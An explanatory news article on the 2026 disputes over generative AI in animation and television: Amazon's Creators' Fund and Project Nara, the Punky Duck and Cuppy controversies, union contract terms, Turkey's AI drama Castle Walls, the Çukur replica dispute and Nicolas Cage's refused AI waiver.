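Animators were the first workers whose whole trade Amazon's AI tools covered. On Wednesday 27 May 2026, at the AI on the Lot conference in Culver City, Amazon launched the GenAI Creators' Fund, showed Project Nara and announced three animated children's series made with their help. By Friday, the best-known creator had quit and apologised, and the artist who created a character in another of the series had called for a boycott.

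### The fund and its first orders

The fund offers money and AI tools to established film-makers, to online creators who have an audience but no professional equipment, and to start-ups working on technical problems in production, according to TheWrap's *Amazon Bolsters AI Production With 3 Animated Series Orders*. It pays for shorts and proofs of concept. The Decoder reported that Amazon has not disclosed the size of the grants. In return, recipients test Nara and report its problems to Amazon.

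*Punky Duck* came from Jorge R. Gutierrez, the Mexican film-maker who directed *The Book of Life* and created *El Tigre* for Nickelodeon and *Maya and the Three* for Netflix. It would follow a punk duck and his best friend, a cat, through a Los Angeles full of giant monsters and telenovela-style family drama. *Love, Diana Music Hunters* sends a young K-pop band into space to restore a planet's music. Albie Hecht, a former Nickelodeon president, created the show at the company pocket.watch and built it around Diana, a YouTube child star. *Cupcake & Friends*, from BuzzFeed Studios, is about a cupcake at a sleepover.

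Amazon's press release, which Vital Thrills' *Amazon MGM Studios Greenlights Three GenAI Projects* reproduced, credits Gutierrez and Hecht as creators of their series. It lists the third series as "Created by BuzzFeed Studios", without naming a person.

Amazon wanted the three projects to demonstrate speed. Gutierrez told the conference that he was used to spending two years on a pilot, and that Amazon had approved his new show after two months. *Amazon MGM backs AI-created kids’ series* (2026), an AFP report carried by Malay Mail, quotes him comparing the experience to having sex "and then someone hands you the baby". Accounts differ on how long the samples took to make. *Amazon’s AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood* gives eight weeks, and The Decoder gives five.

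Software probably accounts for only part of the time saved. Gutierrez said the two months ran from his first pitch to Amazon's approval, and that he had been developing projects at the older studios "for years". A quick decision saves a creator a great deal of time whatever tools he uses, and Amazon could have approved a hand-drawn cartoon just as quickly.

### What Project Nara does, and what people still do

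In most animated series, writers produce a script and actors record the voices early so that animators can match the characters' mouths to the sound. Storyboard artists plan the shots. Designers decide how the characters and places look, and for a 3D show, other artists build them as computer models and add controls for moving them. Animators then make everything move, and lighting artists, compositors and editors finish the picture.

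Much of the labour in animation goes into movement. An eleven-minute cartoon at the usual 24 frames a second has 15,840 frames. If the artists hold each drawing for two frames, as is common in hand-drawn work, they need 7,920 drawings. A lead animator might draw one in four of those, the "keys" that define a gesture, and leave the other 5,940 to artists called inbetweeners. In 3D, software has long filled in the movement between poses, but animators still spend days correcting the result.

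Nara puts these jobs into one online workspace, where a team can generate video, edit it, leave notes and track the progress of each shot. It also connects AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps for a user, to the software animators already have. Amazon has said little about how the three teams used Nara from day to day. *Amazon Unveils Its First GenAI Animation Projects*, from the animation news site Cartoon Brew, reports that the company was looking for projects that used AI in previsualisation, asset generation and production workflows.

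Suppose a script has a duck chasing a bus down Sunset Boulevard. One person writes the scene and another voices the duck. Cheng told Variety that all three projects involved human actors and voice talent. In previsualisation, the next step, a director could describe the chase to an AI tool or give it a few storyboard sketches, look at several rough moving versions the same morning and choose the camera angles. Asset generation means making the reusable pieces, such as the bus, the shopfronts and the pedestrians. Someone still has to decide what the duck looks like, because every later shot must match that design.

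Such a system can produce animation in two ways. A video generator can make the finished chase from reference pictures and a description, without keys or inbetweens. This is fast, but an animator who dislikes the angle of one wing may have to ask for a new shot and lose the parts she liked. Alternatively, an agent can work inside a program such as Maya or Blender on a model the animator can still adjust by hand. Cheng evidently had the problem with video generators in mind when he repeated creators' complaint that "AI will not do what you want it to do". He said existing generators were built for social media and that Amazon was turning them into tools for the industry.

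People then judge the shots, correct them and edit them together. Nara shortens the work between those decisions, which is the work most people on a conventional crew do.

Nara also tracks human input so that Amazon can copyright the result and make money from it, Cheng explained, according to creativetechorbit. Anyone registering a work with the US Copyright Office has to disclose substantial AI-generated material, so a log showing who designed the duck and who changed the shot is useful evidence.

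### Punky Duck, from Wednesday to Friday

On Wednesday Gutierrez appeared on stage with the other creators to encourage artists to learn the tools. "The secret sauce is humans," he said, and he predicted that "crappy AI slop" would make original work look more original.

Cartoon Brew wrote that it was hardly surprising for content farms and former studio executives to adopt generative AI, but that it was surprising for Gutierrez. Artists knew him for handmade-looking films, personal stories and public support for their craft. TheWrap's *Jorge Gutierrez Drops Out of Amazon’s GenAI Series After Backlash* noted that he had also criticised generative AI in social media posts in 2023, 2024 and 2025. *Punky Duck* even imitated the look of stop-motion, in which animators move physical puppets in tiny steps.

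As the criticism grew, he told Cartoon Brew, "Artists driving tech, and not the other way around, is my goal." He called the series a big experiment, promised to be as cautious as possible, and said having a studio take a chance on an original idea felt "like a miracle these days". In a statement to the Los Angeles Times, quoted in C21Media's *Cuppy creator slams BuzzFeed Studios over Amazon AI animation based on character*, he conceded that the experiment "might not work".

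On Thursday, Gutierrez wrote on X that many of his followers were happy for him and many were really angry. He said he would leave the comments open but report any death threats and anyone who threatened his family. "Come at me all you want and need, just leave my family alone," he wrote, in a post reproduced by Bleeding Cool's *Jorge R. Gutierrez Cutting Ties with Amazon/AI Animation Program*. Gizmodo (2026) reported that the reaction had escalated to death threats against his family. Somebody edited his Wikipedia page to call him a "sellout".

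Gutierrez's peers were disappointed too. Guillermo del Toro, who had produced his film *The Book of Life*, spent the same period promoting *I Am Frankelda*, Mexico's first stop-motion feature, and other animated films as "made by humans for humans". Kotaku (2026) noted that del Toro never mentioned Gutierrez. He may only have been promoting films he loved, but animators would easily have connected the phrase to Gutierrez.

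On Friday 29 May, Gutierrez withdrew. "I will not be making a Punky Duck series," he wrote. "Actions speak louder than words." He said he had meant to show new and experienced artists driving the technology, and he offered his "sincerest apology to those I upset". An Amazon spokesperson later said that the company respected his decision and remained excited about the fund.

Jamie Lang, Cartoon Brew's editor-in-chief, noted that Gutierrez had not said why he left. Gutierrez apologised for upsetting people, but he didn't say that his argument had been wrong. He may have come to agree with his critics, feared for his family, or worried about his next job. Outsiders can't tell how much persuasion or fear influenced his decision, which makes it an uncomfortable victory for the critics who had only argued with him.

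### The argument between Gutierrez and his critics

The case for what Gutierrez did rests on the assumption that companies will build these tools anyway. If only executives and content farms use them, the tools will suit those users. An artist who joins early can insist on being able to move one wing, and Amazon was asking for that kind of advice.

He could also say that the usual system had not served artists very well. Studios are reluctant to pay for original cartoons, and viewers can wait years between seasons of a series such as *Invincible*. Gizmodo summarised the industry's hope that small teams could animate scenes that now need many people, and that newcomers could use professional tools. These changes would help an unknown animator with a good idea and no studio contacts, even if employed animators had reason to worry.

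Critics thought Amazon would be using him, rather than the other way around. Amazon owned Nara and could accept his advice about wings while ignoring his views on staffing, and his name would reassure other artists. Cartoon Brew described a debate over whether established creators were lending legitimacy to AI productions and so speeding up their adoption. On this view, a respected artist who takes part does more harm than a content farm, because others follow the artist's example.

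They also objected to the tools themselves. Their reasons, according to Cartoon Brew, included copyrighted artwork in the training data, lost jobs, environmental harm and the poor quality of much AI imagery, such as the pictures Amazon chose to advertise the fund.

Amazon's use of its own library for its in-house models addresses only part of the complaint about training, because Nara also relies on other companies' video models. Nara's tracking system may be able to show which model made an image, but it cannot show whose work the model was trained on unless the model's developer has disclosed its training data.

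The complaints about quality and jobs are harder to reconcile. If AI animation is as bad as critics say, audiences should reject it, and it won't replace many animators for long. But the quality might improve, and a studio could lay people off before finding out whether audiences minded. The jobs objection is stronger because it would still apply if the animation got better.

Gutierrez thought that artists inside the programme could change how Amazon used AI, but he left after two days of publicity and his series was never made, so it is hard to tell whether he was right. He might have won a larger crew or better controls, or he might have spent a year on a series that served mainly to advertise Nara. His critics ensured the end of the only series based on an established artist's original idea. The two remaining series used characters that their companies had already made popular online.

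### The cupcake and its creator

Author and illustrator Loryn Brantz created the Good Advice Cupcake, or Cuppy, while working at BuzzFeed. *Meet the Three SVA Alumni Behind BuzzFeed’s ‘Good Advice Cupcake’* (Ferguson, 2019) describes the character as a "lovable, cussing, wide-eyed treat" that Brantz first drew for a different project. Zee Myers, who ran BuzzFeed's Media Labs division, saw more potential in Cuppy, and the two developed the character further in 2018. Brantz said she based Cuppy on her own personality.

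Loryn Brantz, who created the Good Advice Cupcake, heard early on from a leak that BuzzFeed was discussing an AI series. She pleaded with Jonah Peretti, then the chief executive, not to go ahead. She says he tried to persuade her to sign a non-disclosure agreement and she refused, so she was free to speak when Amazon announced *Cupcake & Friends*. Cartoon Brew's *‘Good Advice Cupcake’ Creator Loryn Brantz Condemns BuzzFeed’s AI Animation Plans* printed her statement, in which she said she was "horrified and disgusted" and that BuzzFeed had turned her character into "a soulless AI puppet". She called the series "an assault on artists everywhere" and asked people to boycott BuzzFeed and AI-produced animation.

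Her most specific complaint was that BuzzFeed had "repeatedly assured" her it would never do anything with Cuppy without her input, but had given her no legal means of enforcing that promise and told her she would never need any.

BuzzFeed replied that it would have loved to involve Brantz, but that she had declined because she opposed AI in every form. It said that people would develop the writing, storytelling and animation, with AI as a tool. The company said this was her right, but that her opposition "cannot determine how BuzzFeed develops IP that it owns" or stop the other people on the project from doing their jobs.

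BuzzFeed's reply is a better answer to a charge of excluding Brantz than to the charge of breaking a promise to her. If the company had assured her that nothing would happen without her input, it could say that it had asked for and received it. She evidently understood the assurance to mean that she could say no. In the reply as Cartoon Brew printed it, BuzzFeed neither confirmed nor denied that anyone had made the promise.

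BuzzFeed also compared its use of AI to Walt Disney's adoption of Xerox machines, which it said had made inbetweening easier. Brantz told C21Media that the comparison was wrong. She said the machines only transferred lines that animators had already drawn, so nobody had to draw everything twice, and that "inbetweeners are human artists". She also defended the junior jobs that AI might remove, saying that production assistants learn in them and sometimes become storytellers or producers.

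She is right about the Xerox machines. Disney used them around 1960 to copy pencil drawings onto the transparent sheets that the camera photographed, which inkers had previously done by hand. Every line on the sheet still came from an artist, whereas an image generator produces lines that no artist on the production drew. The machines kept animators' creativity at the centre of the work, but they put many inkers out of work, which also weakens BuzzFeed's comparison.

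### Why a creator may have no veto

Brantz's objection had no obvious legal force because of the work-made-for-hire rule, which also applies to most film scripts. Normally, the person who creates a work owns the copyright and can keep it, sell it or license it on conditions, such as a ban on using a character in AI productions. But when an employee creates a work as part of her job, her employer owns the copyright from the start.

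The rule is narrower for commissioned work. A freelancer's drawing counts as made for hire only if it belongs to one of nine categories in the Copyright Act, which include contributions to a film or other audiovisual work, and both sides agree in writing that it is made for hire. Studios routinely ask for such agreements and commonly add a clause that transfers the rights to them if a court decides the work wasn't made for hire.

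Under US law, an author who transfers her copyright can generally take it back after 35 years, but not if the work was made for hire. Some visual artists also have a limited right to object when an owner distorts their work, with the same exception. The person who created a character as a work made for hire therefore has no copyright claim if the employer changes the character's voice, sells the character to another studio or uses AI to build a series around it.

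Other countries give creators stronger rights. French law gives human creators a lasting right to protect the integrity of their work. In 1991, France's highest court sided with the heirs of the American director John Huston, who objected to a colourised version of *The Asphalt Jungle*, even though Huston had made the film for a Hollywood studio that owned it in the United States. Brantz could not have used the French rule to stop production in California.

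BuzzFeed said Brantz worked on Cuppy while she was a full-time employee, and Ferguson's 2019 article also called her one. Brantz did not say that she held the copyright. If drawing the cupcake was part of her job, BuzzFeed has a strong claim to own it.

An employer can still sign away some of its control. Before Cuppy became popular, Brantz could have asked for a written right to approve any adaptation, or for a guaranteed role in one. But an employee who draws a cupcake for one project is unlikely to hire a lawyer over it, especially if the company has reassured her in conversation. Spoken promises can sometimes bind a company, particularly if someone lost something by relying on them, but Brantz would have to prove exactly what BuzzFeed promised. The call for a boycott was quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, which she did not mention in her statement.

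Her case, unlike Gutierrez's, exposed a gap in Amazon's human-centred language. Cheng's assurance concerned the people who make a programme, so BuzzFeed could satisfy it completely by hiring writers and animators for *Cupcake & Friends*. The A.V. Club's *Web series creator reasonably disgusted that her show was sold to Amazon* argued that Amazon had sold out those ideals before it announced the series. That is a little unfair, because Amazon had never promised that the human at the centre would be the original creator, though most people would probably have assumed so from the phrase "creator in the loop".

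### The Animation Guild's position and its contract

The Animation Guild, which represents more than 6,000 animation workers, does not appear to have issued a statement on Amazon's three series. It had already made its general view public in June 2025, when it joined animation unions from France, the Netherlands and elsewhere in declaring that generative AI had endangered the industry. The coalition also held a public meeting during the animation festival at Annecy in France. Cartoon Brew published the declaration, whose title included the words "world unions declare emergency".

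The Guild's contract, which expires on 31 July 2027 according to The Animation Guild's *Contracts & Wages*, is much milder than that. *3 Animation Guild Leaders to Vote Against New Contract* reported that the contract does not let animators opt out of using generative AI or keep their work out of AI training. The contract also sets no minimum number of animators or other artists for a production. Animated television shows must have at least three writers, unless the studio hires one writer or one writing team for the whole series.

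Mike Rianda, Joey Clift and Kelly Lynne D'Angelo, members of the Guild's negotiating committee, said publicly that they would vote against the agreement because its AI terms contained no real protection. The executive board had unanimously recommended the agreement, calling it the strongest in a decade, with substantial raises and "critical new protections", in a statement published by Animation Magazine (2024). The members ratified it. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported the board's view that the opponents were a minority. They were, but their objections deserve some attention because three of them were negotiators. The same article cited a study, commissioned by the Guild and other artists' groups, which estimated that AI could cost 62,000 entertainment jobs within three years.

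A separate contract for Walt Disney Animation Studios, posted by The Animation Guild (2026), sets out such protections in detail. Its article on AI took effect on 29 June 2025. The contract binds Disney and not Amazon, but it is a good guide to what the union has been able to win from a large employer.

Under that article, Disney may require an employee to use any AI system, including for creative work. It must give her advance written notice if she might have to use generative AI. If the production schedule leaves time, she can ask for a consultation and suggest another way to do the job, but Disney makes the final decision. An artist remains a covered employee while writing prompts and keeps her rights to credit. Disney must also tell a writer if material it gives the writer came from generative AI. It must defend employees against legal claims arising from AI they used at work, as long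 as they followed its policies.

Disney can test an AI system under real working conditions, with Guild members using it temporarily, without the test counting as the kind of technological change that triggers further obligations. Amazon called Nara a beta throughout the spring. A studio with similar terms could argue that much of such a trial fell under the exception, although it would be harder to call the work a test once the company had ordered a full series.

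Disney needs an employee's consent to scan her face or voice for a film, and it may not make that consent a condition of the job. This term is stronger than its equivalent in the 2023 actors' contract, which did not stop producers from turning away an actor who refused a replica. The Guild probably found it easier to win because a studio hires an animator for her drawing and loses little if she refuses to be scanned.

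The union can take violations to arbitration, but the arbitrator has "no authority to prohibit or restrict the use of any AI System". If Disney breaks the rules on notice, it might have to pay compensation, but it can keep using the software. If the Guild asks, the two sides also meet at least twice a year to discuss matters such as whether AI is reducing the hiring of beginners. That question matters because the work AI takes over most easily is often the work beginners learn on, but the article does not require Disney to hire beginners.

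It is unclear whether a Guild contract would have covered Amazon's three series. That depends on which company employed the artists and whether that company had signed one, and neither Amazon nor its partners appears to have said. Even a Guild contract would not have given artists the right to refuse the software, and it would not have helped Brantz, who wasn't working on the series.

### What the backlash changed

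The animators' revolt stopped a series, which no arbitrator could have done under the Disney terms. It took two days, and the participants needed no vote and paid no legal fees. It also showed other well-known artists what might happen if they accepted Amazon's money, although nobody can count how many people quietly turned the fund down.

Gizmodo concluded from the episode that public anger could make those who had "cozied up" to AI back off. That was true of Gutierrez, who depended on the goodwill of the artists and fans who were angry with him and would need animators for the Speedy Gonzales film he was developing with Warner Bros. BuzzFeed had much less to lose. It had closed its newsroom and was trying to build a business in AI-made entertainment, so people who would boycott it over AI may not have been customers it expected to win. BuzzFeed kept its series, and Amazon kept the fund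 and Nara.

The backlash therefore fell hardest on the participant who had promised to be careful. It produced no rule on crew sizes and no commitment about outside models' training data. Amazon could easily have addressed Brantz's complaint by requiring anyone who applies to the fund with an existing character to show that its original creator agrees, but it does not appear to have done so. Other companies did not change course either. Netflix had recently launched an animation studio built around generative AI and was hiring for it when the backlash began.

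Fans of the hit film *KPop Demon Hunters* complained that *Love, Diana Music Hunters* looked like a poor copy of it, Creative Bloq reported. No artist publicly said that the series had taken her character, and Hecht was not known for defending handmade animation, so the series faced little beyond mockery that week.

Amazon gave no release dates for the series in May, and by December 2026 it does not appear to have released or cancelled either of the two remaining series, or announced when they would arrive. In *Amazon Has TV's First Fully AI-Made Series. There's No Going Back*, published at the end of October, Barmack (2026) identified the first such series as a Turkish drama that Prime Video had bought, which suggests that neither cartoon had reached the service by then. A six-month delay is normal in animation and would not prove that the protests had any effect, though it looks slow for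 a programme whose speed Amazon boasted about when introducing it.

Brantz's boycott can't have much effect until the shows are released. Even then, it may have trouble reaching their audience. The artists who shared her statement are mostly adults with strong views about how cartoons get made, while both series are for children, many of whom already follow Diana on YouTube.

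## Castle Walls, an AI-generated drama made outside the Hollywood contracts

Prime Video released the AI-generated drama *Castle Walls* (*Surlar* in Turkish) worldwide on 12 August 2026, before either of Amazon's remaining AI cartoons appeared. It has two 15-minute episodes about Alamut, a medieval mountain fortress in what is now Iran. Its maker, AI Yapım, is a subsidiary of Ay Yapım, the Turkish company that produced *Endless Love*, the first Turkish series to win an International Emmy.

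Much of the published detail comes from AI Yapım's own announcement, which todotvnews (2026) carried. The company said the show was the first "fully AI-generated" work of "long-form" television that a big international streaming service had launched worldwide, including in the United States. "Long-form" is a questionable label for half an hour of drama, since a single episode of a Turkish prime-time series often runs for two hours. Variety's *AI-Generated Turkish Series ‘Castle Walls’ Launches on Prime Video* (2026) was more cautious, describing the premiere as "what is being touted as" a first.

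### From sketches to finished shots

Kerem Deren and Çisil Hazal Tenim, who had worked on the historical drama *El Turco*, wrote the series. Artists then drew the characters and locations by hand. AI Yapım included these drawings in its press kit to show where people had done the creative work, according to GamesBeat's *Amazon draws on Assassin’s Creed lore*.

The team next used AI to develop ideas and improve its prompts. It planned the shots with a storyboard system it had built. It generated the video with its own model, AYDNA, which it said it had trained only on Ay Yapım's licensed catalogue.

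AYDNA is a diffusion model. To train one, developers add random visual noise to existing clips and adjust the model until it can remove the noise. The trained model can then turn pure noise into a new clip by removing the noise in steps, guided by a description or a picture. Given a sketch of a guard on a wall, the model fills in what the sketch leaves out, such as the texture of his cloak and the way he turns his head.

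The team also used ChatGPT, Midjourney, Runway, Veo and Kling, according to *Сериал "Стены замка" стал первым ИИ-проектом на крупном стриминге* (Кондратьева, 2026), a summary of Variety's report for the Russian news site Vesti. AI Yapım's assurance about licensed training material covered AYDNA but none of these other companies' products. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in 2025, accusing it of copying their characters, so using Midjourney makes it hard to claim that the production avoided the industry's dispute over training data.

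For the first episode, the team worked shot by shot using inpainting, in which an artist marks part of an image and the software redraws only that part. The artist might keep the guard's face, replace the wall behind him, and then do the same for the next image. The second episode used tools about two years newer, and GamesBeat said the difference was visible on screen. The older method needed more labour, but AI Yapım has not said how many artists worked on each episode. If the second needed fewer, the series would be an example of how quickly a new skill in AI production can lose its value.

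Finally, professional voice actors recorded the dialogue in every language.

### What "fully AI-generated" left out

AI Yapım announced that it had made the series "end to end using artificial intelligence" and that people had made all the creative decisions. Both can be true if "end to end" means that the team used AI at every stage. But "fully AI-generated" suggests that software produced the whole programme, which contradicts AI Yapım's own account of the writers, sketches and voices.

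When Ay Yapım released the trailer, aivancity's article *Castle Walls* reported that AI models had produced everything from the script to the music and voices, under the supervision of technical teams. By the premiere, Ay Yapım was crediting two writers and human voice actors. It may have changed the production in between, or aivancity may have taken the word "fully" in the label literally.

*Castle Walls* is more usefully described as a drama with a human-written script and AI-generated pictures. That is nearly the reverse of *Sunspring*, an early experiment in which a human director and crew filmed an AI-written screenplay. *The New Threshold of Creative Labor* (2026), a study of Turkish film professionals, contrasts such experiments with newer films whose imagery comes entirely from AI, and it classes *Castle Walls* as "AI-assisted production". Barmack called the drama "fully AI-made"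 in a headline in The Ankler but wrote in the article that AI had done "much of the visual work".

Writers could cite the series as evidence that an AI production still needs a human script, but camera operators could take little comfort from it.

### Did AI replace the actors?

The makers told Variety that AI had not replaced actors or artists, according to Кондратьева's summary. They said in the announcement that "acting performances are not AI-generated". That claim is reasonable if they meant the voices, because much of a performance is in the voice and Ay Yapım could have generated the voices too.

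But a screen actor also performs with her face and body. AI Yapım described no filming of actors for *Castle Walls*, and a model that generates a character's picture also generates how he frowns, hesitates and walks. If performers did supply those movements, the company could say so, which would make its claim much stronger. AI Yapım was selling a historical drama and compared it with its parent company's live-action series, so it makes sense to ask about actors rather than animators, as one would for a cartoon, where nobody expects to see an actor on screen.

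The Ankler published a still of two men in armour preparing for battle. In a conventional production, a casting director would have found two actors, who would have learned the scene, tried several ways of playing it and trained with the weapons. Costumers would have fitted the armour. A camera crew would have chosen the lenses, lit the actors and kept them in focus, while a sound crew recorded them. Extras would have played soldiers and servants on the walls, and stunt performers would have taken the falls. Builders would have needed weeks to make the castle, unless the production found a real one.

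Suppose a crew films five finished minutes a day and completes the series in six days. The production employs 60 crew members and six actors throughout, and 40 extras for two of the days. That is 360 days of work for the crew, 36 for the actors and 80 for the extras, a total of 476. If six voice actors each record the original dialogue in a day, they get six days of work. Dubbing into other languages adds more, but a live-action series sold abroad would often have needed dubbing too. These numbers are invented, but voice work would have to be many times larger than this to make up for the work lost by not filming.

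The makers' best defense is the one Jon Erwin gave for *Moses*, that nobody lost a job because the series would never have existed otherwise. Ay Yapım might well have refused to build a fortress for a half-hour experiment. But the company already knew how to make a historical drama with actors and a crew, since its catalogue includes *El Turco*, by the same writers. *Castle Walls* has displaced very little work if it remains an experiment, but the defense fails if it leads Ay Yapım to generate a series it would otherwise have filmed.

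### Where the American contracts stop

American union contracts almost certainly did not cover *Castle Walls*. SAG-AFTRA's contracts with the studios bind the companies that sign them, for the work they cover. Showing a finished programme on Prime Video does not make Amazon the employer of everyone who worked on it. Neither Amazon nor Ay Yapım appears to have published the terms of their deal for the series, but AI Yapım is the named producer, and there are no reports that Amazon commissioned it.

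If one of Amazon's own production companies in Los Angeles wants to generate the harbour pilot instead of hiring an actor, it has to notify SAG-AFTRA, bargain, and meet the 2026 contract's test for Synthetics. Amazon has none of these obligations if it buys the finished series, with the same generated character, from a company in Istanbul that never signed the contract, even when it streams the series to American viewers on the same service.

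American involvement could bring some of the work under a union contract. If a company that has signed SAG-AFTRA's separate dubbing agreement records the English voices, that agreement can protect those actors, but it doesn't cover anyone else on the series. If Amazon orders a programme from a foreign producer, pays for it as the work proceeds and controls the main decisions, a union has a stronger case that Amazon is the real producer. The union would still have to show that the contract covers the people and the place. The question of place came up with *House of David* in Greece, even though Amazon MGM Studios was one of its makers.

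SAG-AFTRA's Global Rule One also bars members from taking covered work anywhere in the world without a union contract. This gives foreign producers a reason to sign one if they want American stars, but not if they generate the whole cast.

The unions could try to close this gap in 2030 by asking the studios not to buy programmes with generated casts, but American labour law generally bars a union and an employer from agreeing that the employer will stop dealing in another company's products. The Supreme Court has allowed exceptions for clauses that protect work the union's members already do. A narrow rule might therefore survive, perhaps one that stopped a studio from sending abroad a series it would otherwise have made itself. A general ban on foreign AI dramas would be much harder to defend.

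Amazon's March pledge always to use human actors does not close the gap either, because it is most naturally read as covering only the films and series Amazon makes. The company could decide on its own to extend the pledge to those it buys. Streamers routinely ask sellers to guarantee that they own the necessary rights, and Amazon could also ask its sellers to guarantee that every performer whose likeness appears has agreed to its use.

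### The Çukur film and the actor who objected

That guarantee would have been useful for Amazon's next purchase from the same company. Erkan Kolçak Köstendil played Vartolu Saadettin, one of the best-known characters in Ay Yapım's hit crime series *Çukur* (*The Pit*). On 10 October, Maslak (2026) reported in *Çukur dizisi hayranlarına müjde! Vartolu Sadettin geri dönüyor!* that Prime Video had bought the worldwide rights to *Çukur: Vartolu*, an AI film about the character that goes back to his childhood. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ ile yapılan Çukur* also described the film as a journey into the series' past.

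Barmack, a former Netflix executive, discussed both purchases on 27 October. He wrote that Hollywood had long accepted AI that cleaned up a shot or generated a background, as long as it did not become the entertainment itself. Amazon was now making AI a visible selling point, he argued, while Netflix and Ben Affleck were building it into production where audiences would hardly see it. Antonio Banderas's planned epic *Cortés* represented a third approach, using AI to make an expensive-looking film cheap enough to finance.

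An openly AI-generated show like *Castle Walls* has one advantage for workers, because they know AI is being used. Actors can argue about the show in public, whereas an effects artist may never learn that a hidden AI tool did the job she would have had. Barmack also listed questions that Amazon and others had gone ahead without settling, including who owns an actor's face or voice.

Two weeks later, Köstendil raised that question himself. After the trailer for *Çukur: Vartolu* came out, he posted the AI version of Vartolu and objected to it, as TGRT Haber's *Erkan Kolçak Köstendil Ay Yapım'ın yapay zeka karakterine tepki gösterdi* (2026) reported on 11 November. Yasemin's *Habersiz yapay zeka kopyası kriz çıkardı* (2026) reported that the film used a digital copy of him without his permission, and that the actors' union, Oyuncular Sendikası, had also taken up the matter by 15 November.

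The dispute grew after a screening at the Istanbul edition of the World AI Film Festival. AI Yapım leads the festival's Turkish chapter. The festival also featured a presentation on how the film was made, according to Webrazzi's *WAiFF İstanbul'da ödül alan yapay zeka destekli yapımlar Cannes'da yarışacak* (2026). The presentation was meant to showcase the company's methods.

If Yasemin's account is right, the *Çukur* film is a more serious case for actors than *Castle Walls*, because viewers know Vartolu by Köstendil's face, while the guards of Alamut need not resemble anyone. A producer who owns the series and the character may still lack the right to generate a new performance with his face. That may depend on Köstendil's original *Çukur* contract and on how Turkish law protects performers and a person's image. Erwin's argument is also weaker here, because a conventional film about a younger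 Vartolu would have needed either Köstendil or a younger actor to play him.

The dispute also raises doubts about how much AYDNA's use of licensed training material should reassure actors. Ay Yapım drew that material from a catalogue that includes *Çukur*. The company may have the right to use the footage, but the people in it may never have agreed to its use in training AI.

Turkey's actors' union, Oyuncular Sendikası, had anticipated the risks of AI. Its glossary for members, *Yapay Zeka Terimleri ve Kullanımları* (2025), explained the "digital twin", roughly what American contracts call a digital replica. A month later, the union included AI in *Set Çalışma İlkeleri* (2026), its minimum standards for work before, during and after a shoot, which also cover safety and the treatment of child actors. The union issued these standards itself, and they do not have the force of the agreements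 SAG-AFTRA negotiates with the studios.

Two days after Köstendil's protest made the news, the union's president, the actor Zuhal Olcay, called for a more basic change. Haberler's *Zuhal Olcay, oyuncuların işçi statüsüne geçmesi gerektiğini söyledi* (2026) reported that Olcay said actors should have the legal status of employees, at a discussion in Ankara about insecure work and the rights actors sign away in their contracts. Without that status, unions have difficulty bargaining collectively for them. If one of Amazon's own companies wanted to copy an American actor from old footage, she would have a contractual right to refuse, a minimum fee if she agreed, and a union that could take the company to arbitration. Köstendil has to rely instead on his fame, his union's support and whatever a Turkish court might award him.

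## Nicolas Cage's refusal to sign an AI waiver

Nicolas Cage says Amazon asked for his consent before using AI and he refused, whereas Köstendil objected to an AI version of himself that already existed. On 10 October 2026, at New York Comic Con, Cage told fans he had turned down an AI waiver for *Spider-Noir*, a Prime Video superhero series and his first leading role on television. An AI waiver is a document in which a performer consents to stated uses of AI on their work or gives up objections to them. "I didn't sign the waiver to let them use AI on Spider-Noir," he said, according to GamesRadar+'s *Spider-Noir star Nicolas Cage says he refused to sign an AI waiver*, which took the quotation from The Hollywood Reporter. He added that he was "probably not going to be working with that studio again", but said "that's OK".

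Cage described Amazon as "a very AI-friendly company" that had put $50 billion into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. "I am not an AI-friendly actor, so it's like, connect those dots!" he said (Ray, 2026, *Nicolas Cage Says He 'Probably' Won't Work With Amazon Again*, TheWrap).

According to Lee (2026), in *Nicolas Cage Says He Refused an AI Waiver for Spider-Noir*, Variety also covered the panel but treated the request as an allegation and did not include Amazon's side. Neither Amazon nor Sony, its partner on the series, appears to have replied publicly since. Cage's own account is therefore the only evidence for the request, and he did not say when it came or which uses of AI it covered. The Chinese news site Guancha, in *尼古拉斯·凯奇炮轰亚马逊* (2026), said the request came midway through the shoot but gave no source.

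It is also unclear which company wanted the signature. According to Amazon's publicity, Sony Pictures Television produces *Spider-Noir* exclusively for Prime Video and MGM+, Amazon's other channel. A Sony company therefore probably employed Cage, and the employer would normally request consent. Amazon may have asked as the buyer, or Cage may have used "Amazon" to refer to both companies.

Cage's refusal fits what he had been saying for two years. In July 2024 he said he feared that studios would "steal my body" (Lake, 2024, *‘Longlegs’ star Nicolas Cage is terrified about AI’s influence on Hollywood*, Fortune). According to Guancha, he told The New Yorker that year that he was about to have his body scanned twice in one day, once for a series and once for a film. He didn't name the series, but reporters assumed it was *Spider-Noir*, the only live-action series he had announced. If they were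 right, a digital model of Cage already existed, and the waiver may have concerned what the producers could do with it.

That October, at the Newport Beach Film Festival, he warned ten young actors about "EBDR", short for employment-based digital replica. "We are the instruments as film actors," Fox News quoted him as saying. He told them to refuse such replicas even under the protections their union had won in 2023, according to Futurism. Given that record, it is easy to believe that he would refuse a waiver, but we can't infer from it what Amazon asked for.

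### Why *Spider-Noir* ended

Prime Video had cancelled the series five weeks before the panel, after one season of eight episodes. Cage invited his audience to link the cancellation to his refusal, and GamesRadar+ ran a headline saying that the refusal "may be why season 2 isn't on the way". In the article, GamesRadar+ acknowledged that Amazon had given no official reason.

Prime Video reportedly cancelled *Spider-Noir* because it cost too much for the audience it kept. Most of this account comes from the trade publication Deadline, whose figures Business Today's *Nicolas Cage’s Spider-Noir Comes To An End After One Season* (2026) repeated. Americans watched 851 million minutes in the first week and 2.6 billion over the first six. The other five weeks therefore averaged about 350 million, or 41 per cent of the first week's figure. Some decline is normal when a service releases every episode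 at once, as Prime Video did. But Meenan (2026), in *Why Nicolas Cage's Spider-Noir Was Canceled At Prime Video*, noted that the series quickly lost second place in Nielsen's ranking of original shows.

*Spider-Noir* was also expensive, since it had superhero effects, a 1930s setting, and both colour and black-and-white versions. GamesRadar+'s *Spider-Noir canceled after one season at Prime Video* mentioned reports of a budget of around $400 million. That figure is doubtful, because Cosmic Book News' *Spider-Noir Season 2* repeated it but then added an update saying that nobody had confirmed it and that the real number was much lower. Before the series came out, Inverse relayed a report that its producers, Phil Lord and Christopher Miller, were already in disputes over its budget.

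Prestige was part of the case for a second season. TVLine's *Spider-Noir, Starring Nicolas Cage, Canceled At Prime Video After 1 Season* (2026) listed 11 Emmy nominations for the show, more than any other Prime Video programme received that year, and it won several of the awards within days of the cancellation. But the nominations were mostly in technical categories, such as production design and stunt coordination, which probably attract fewer viewers than acting prizes.

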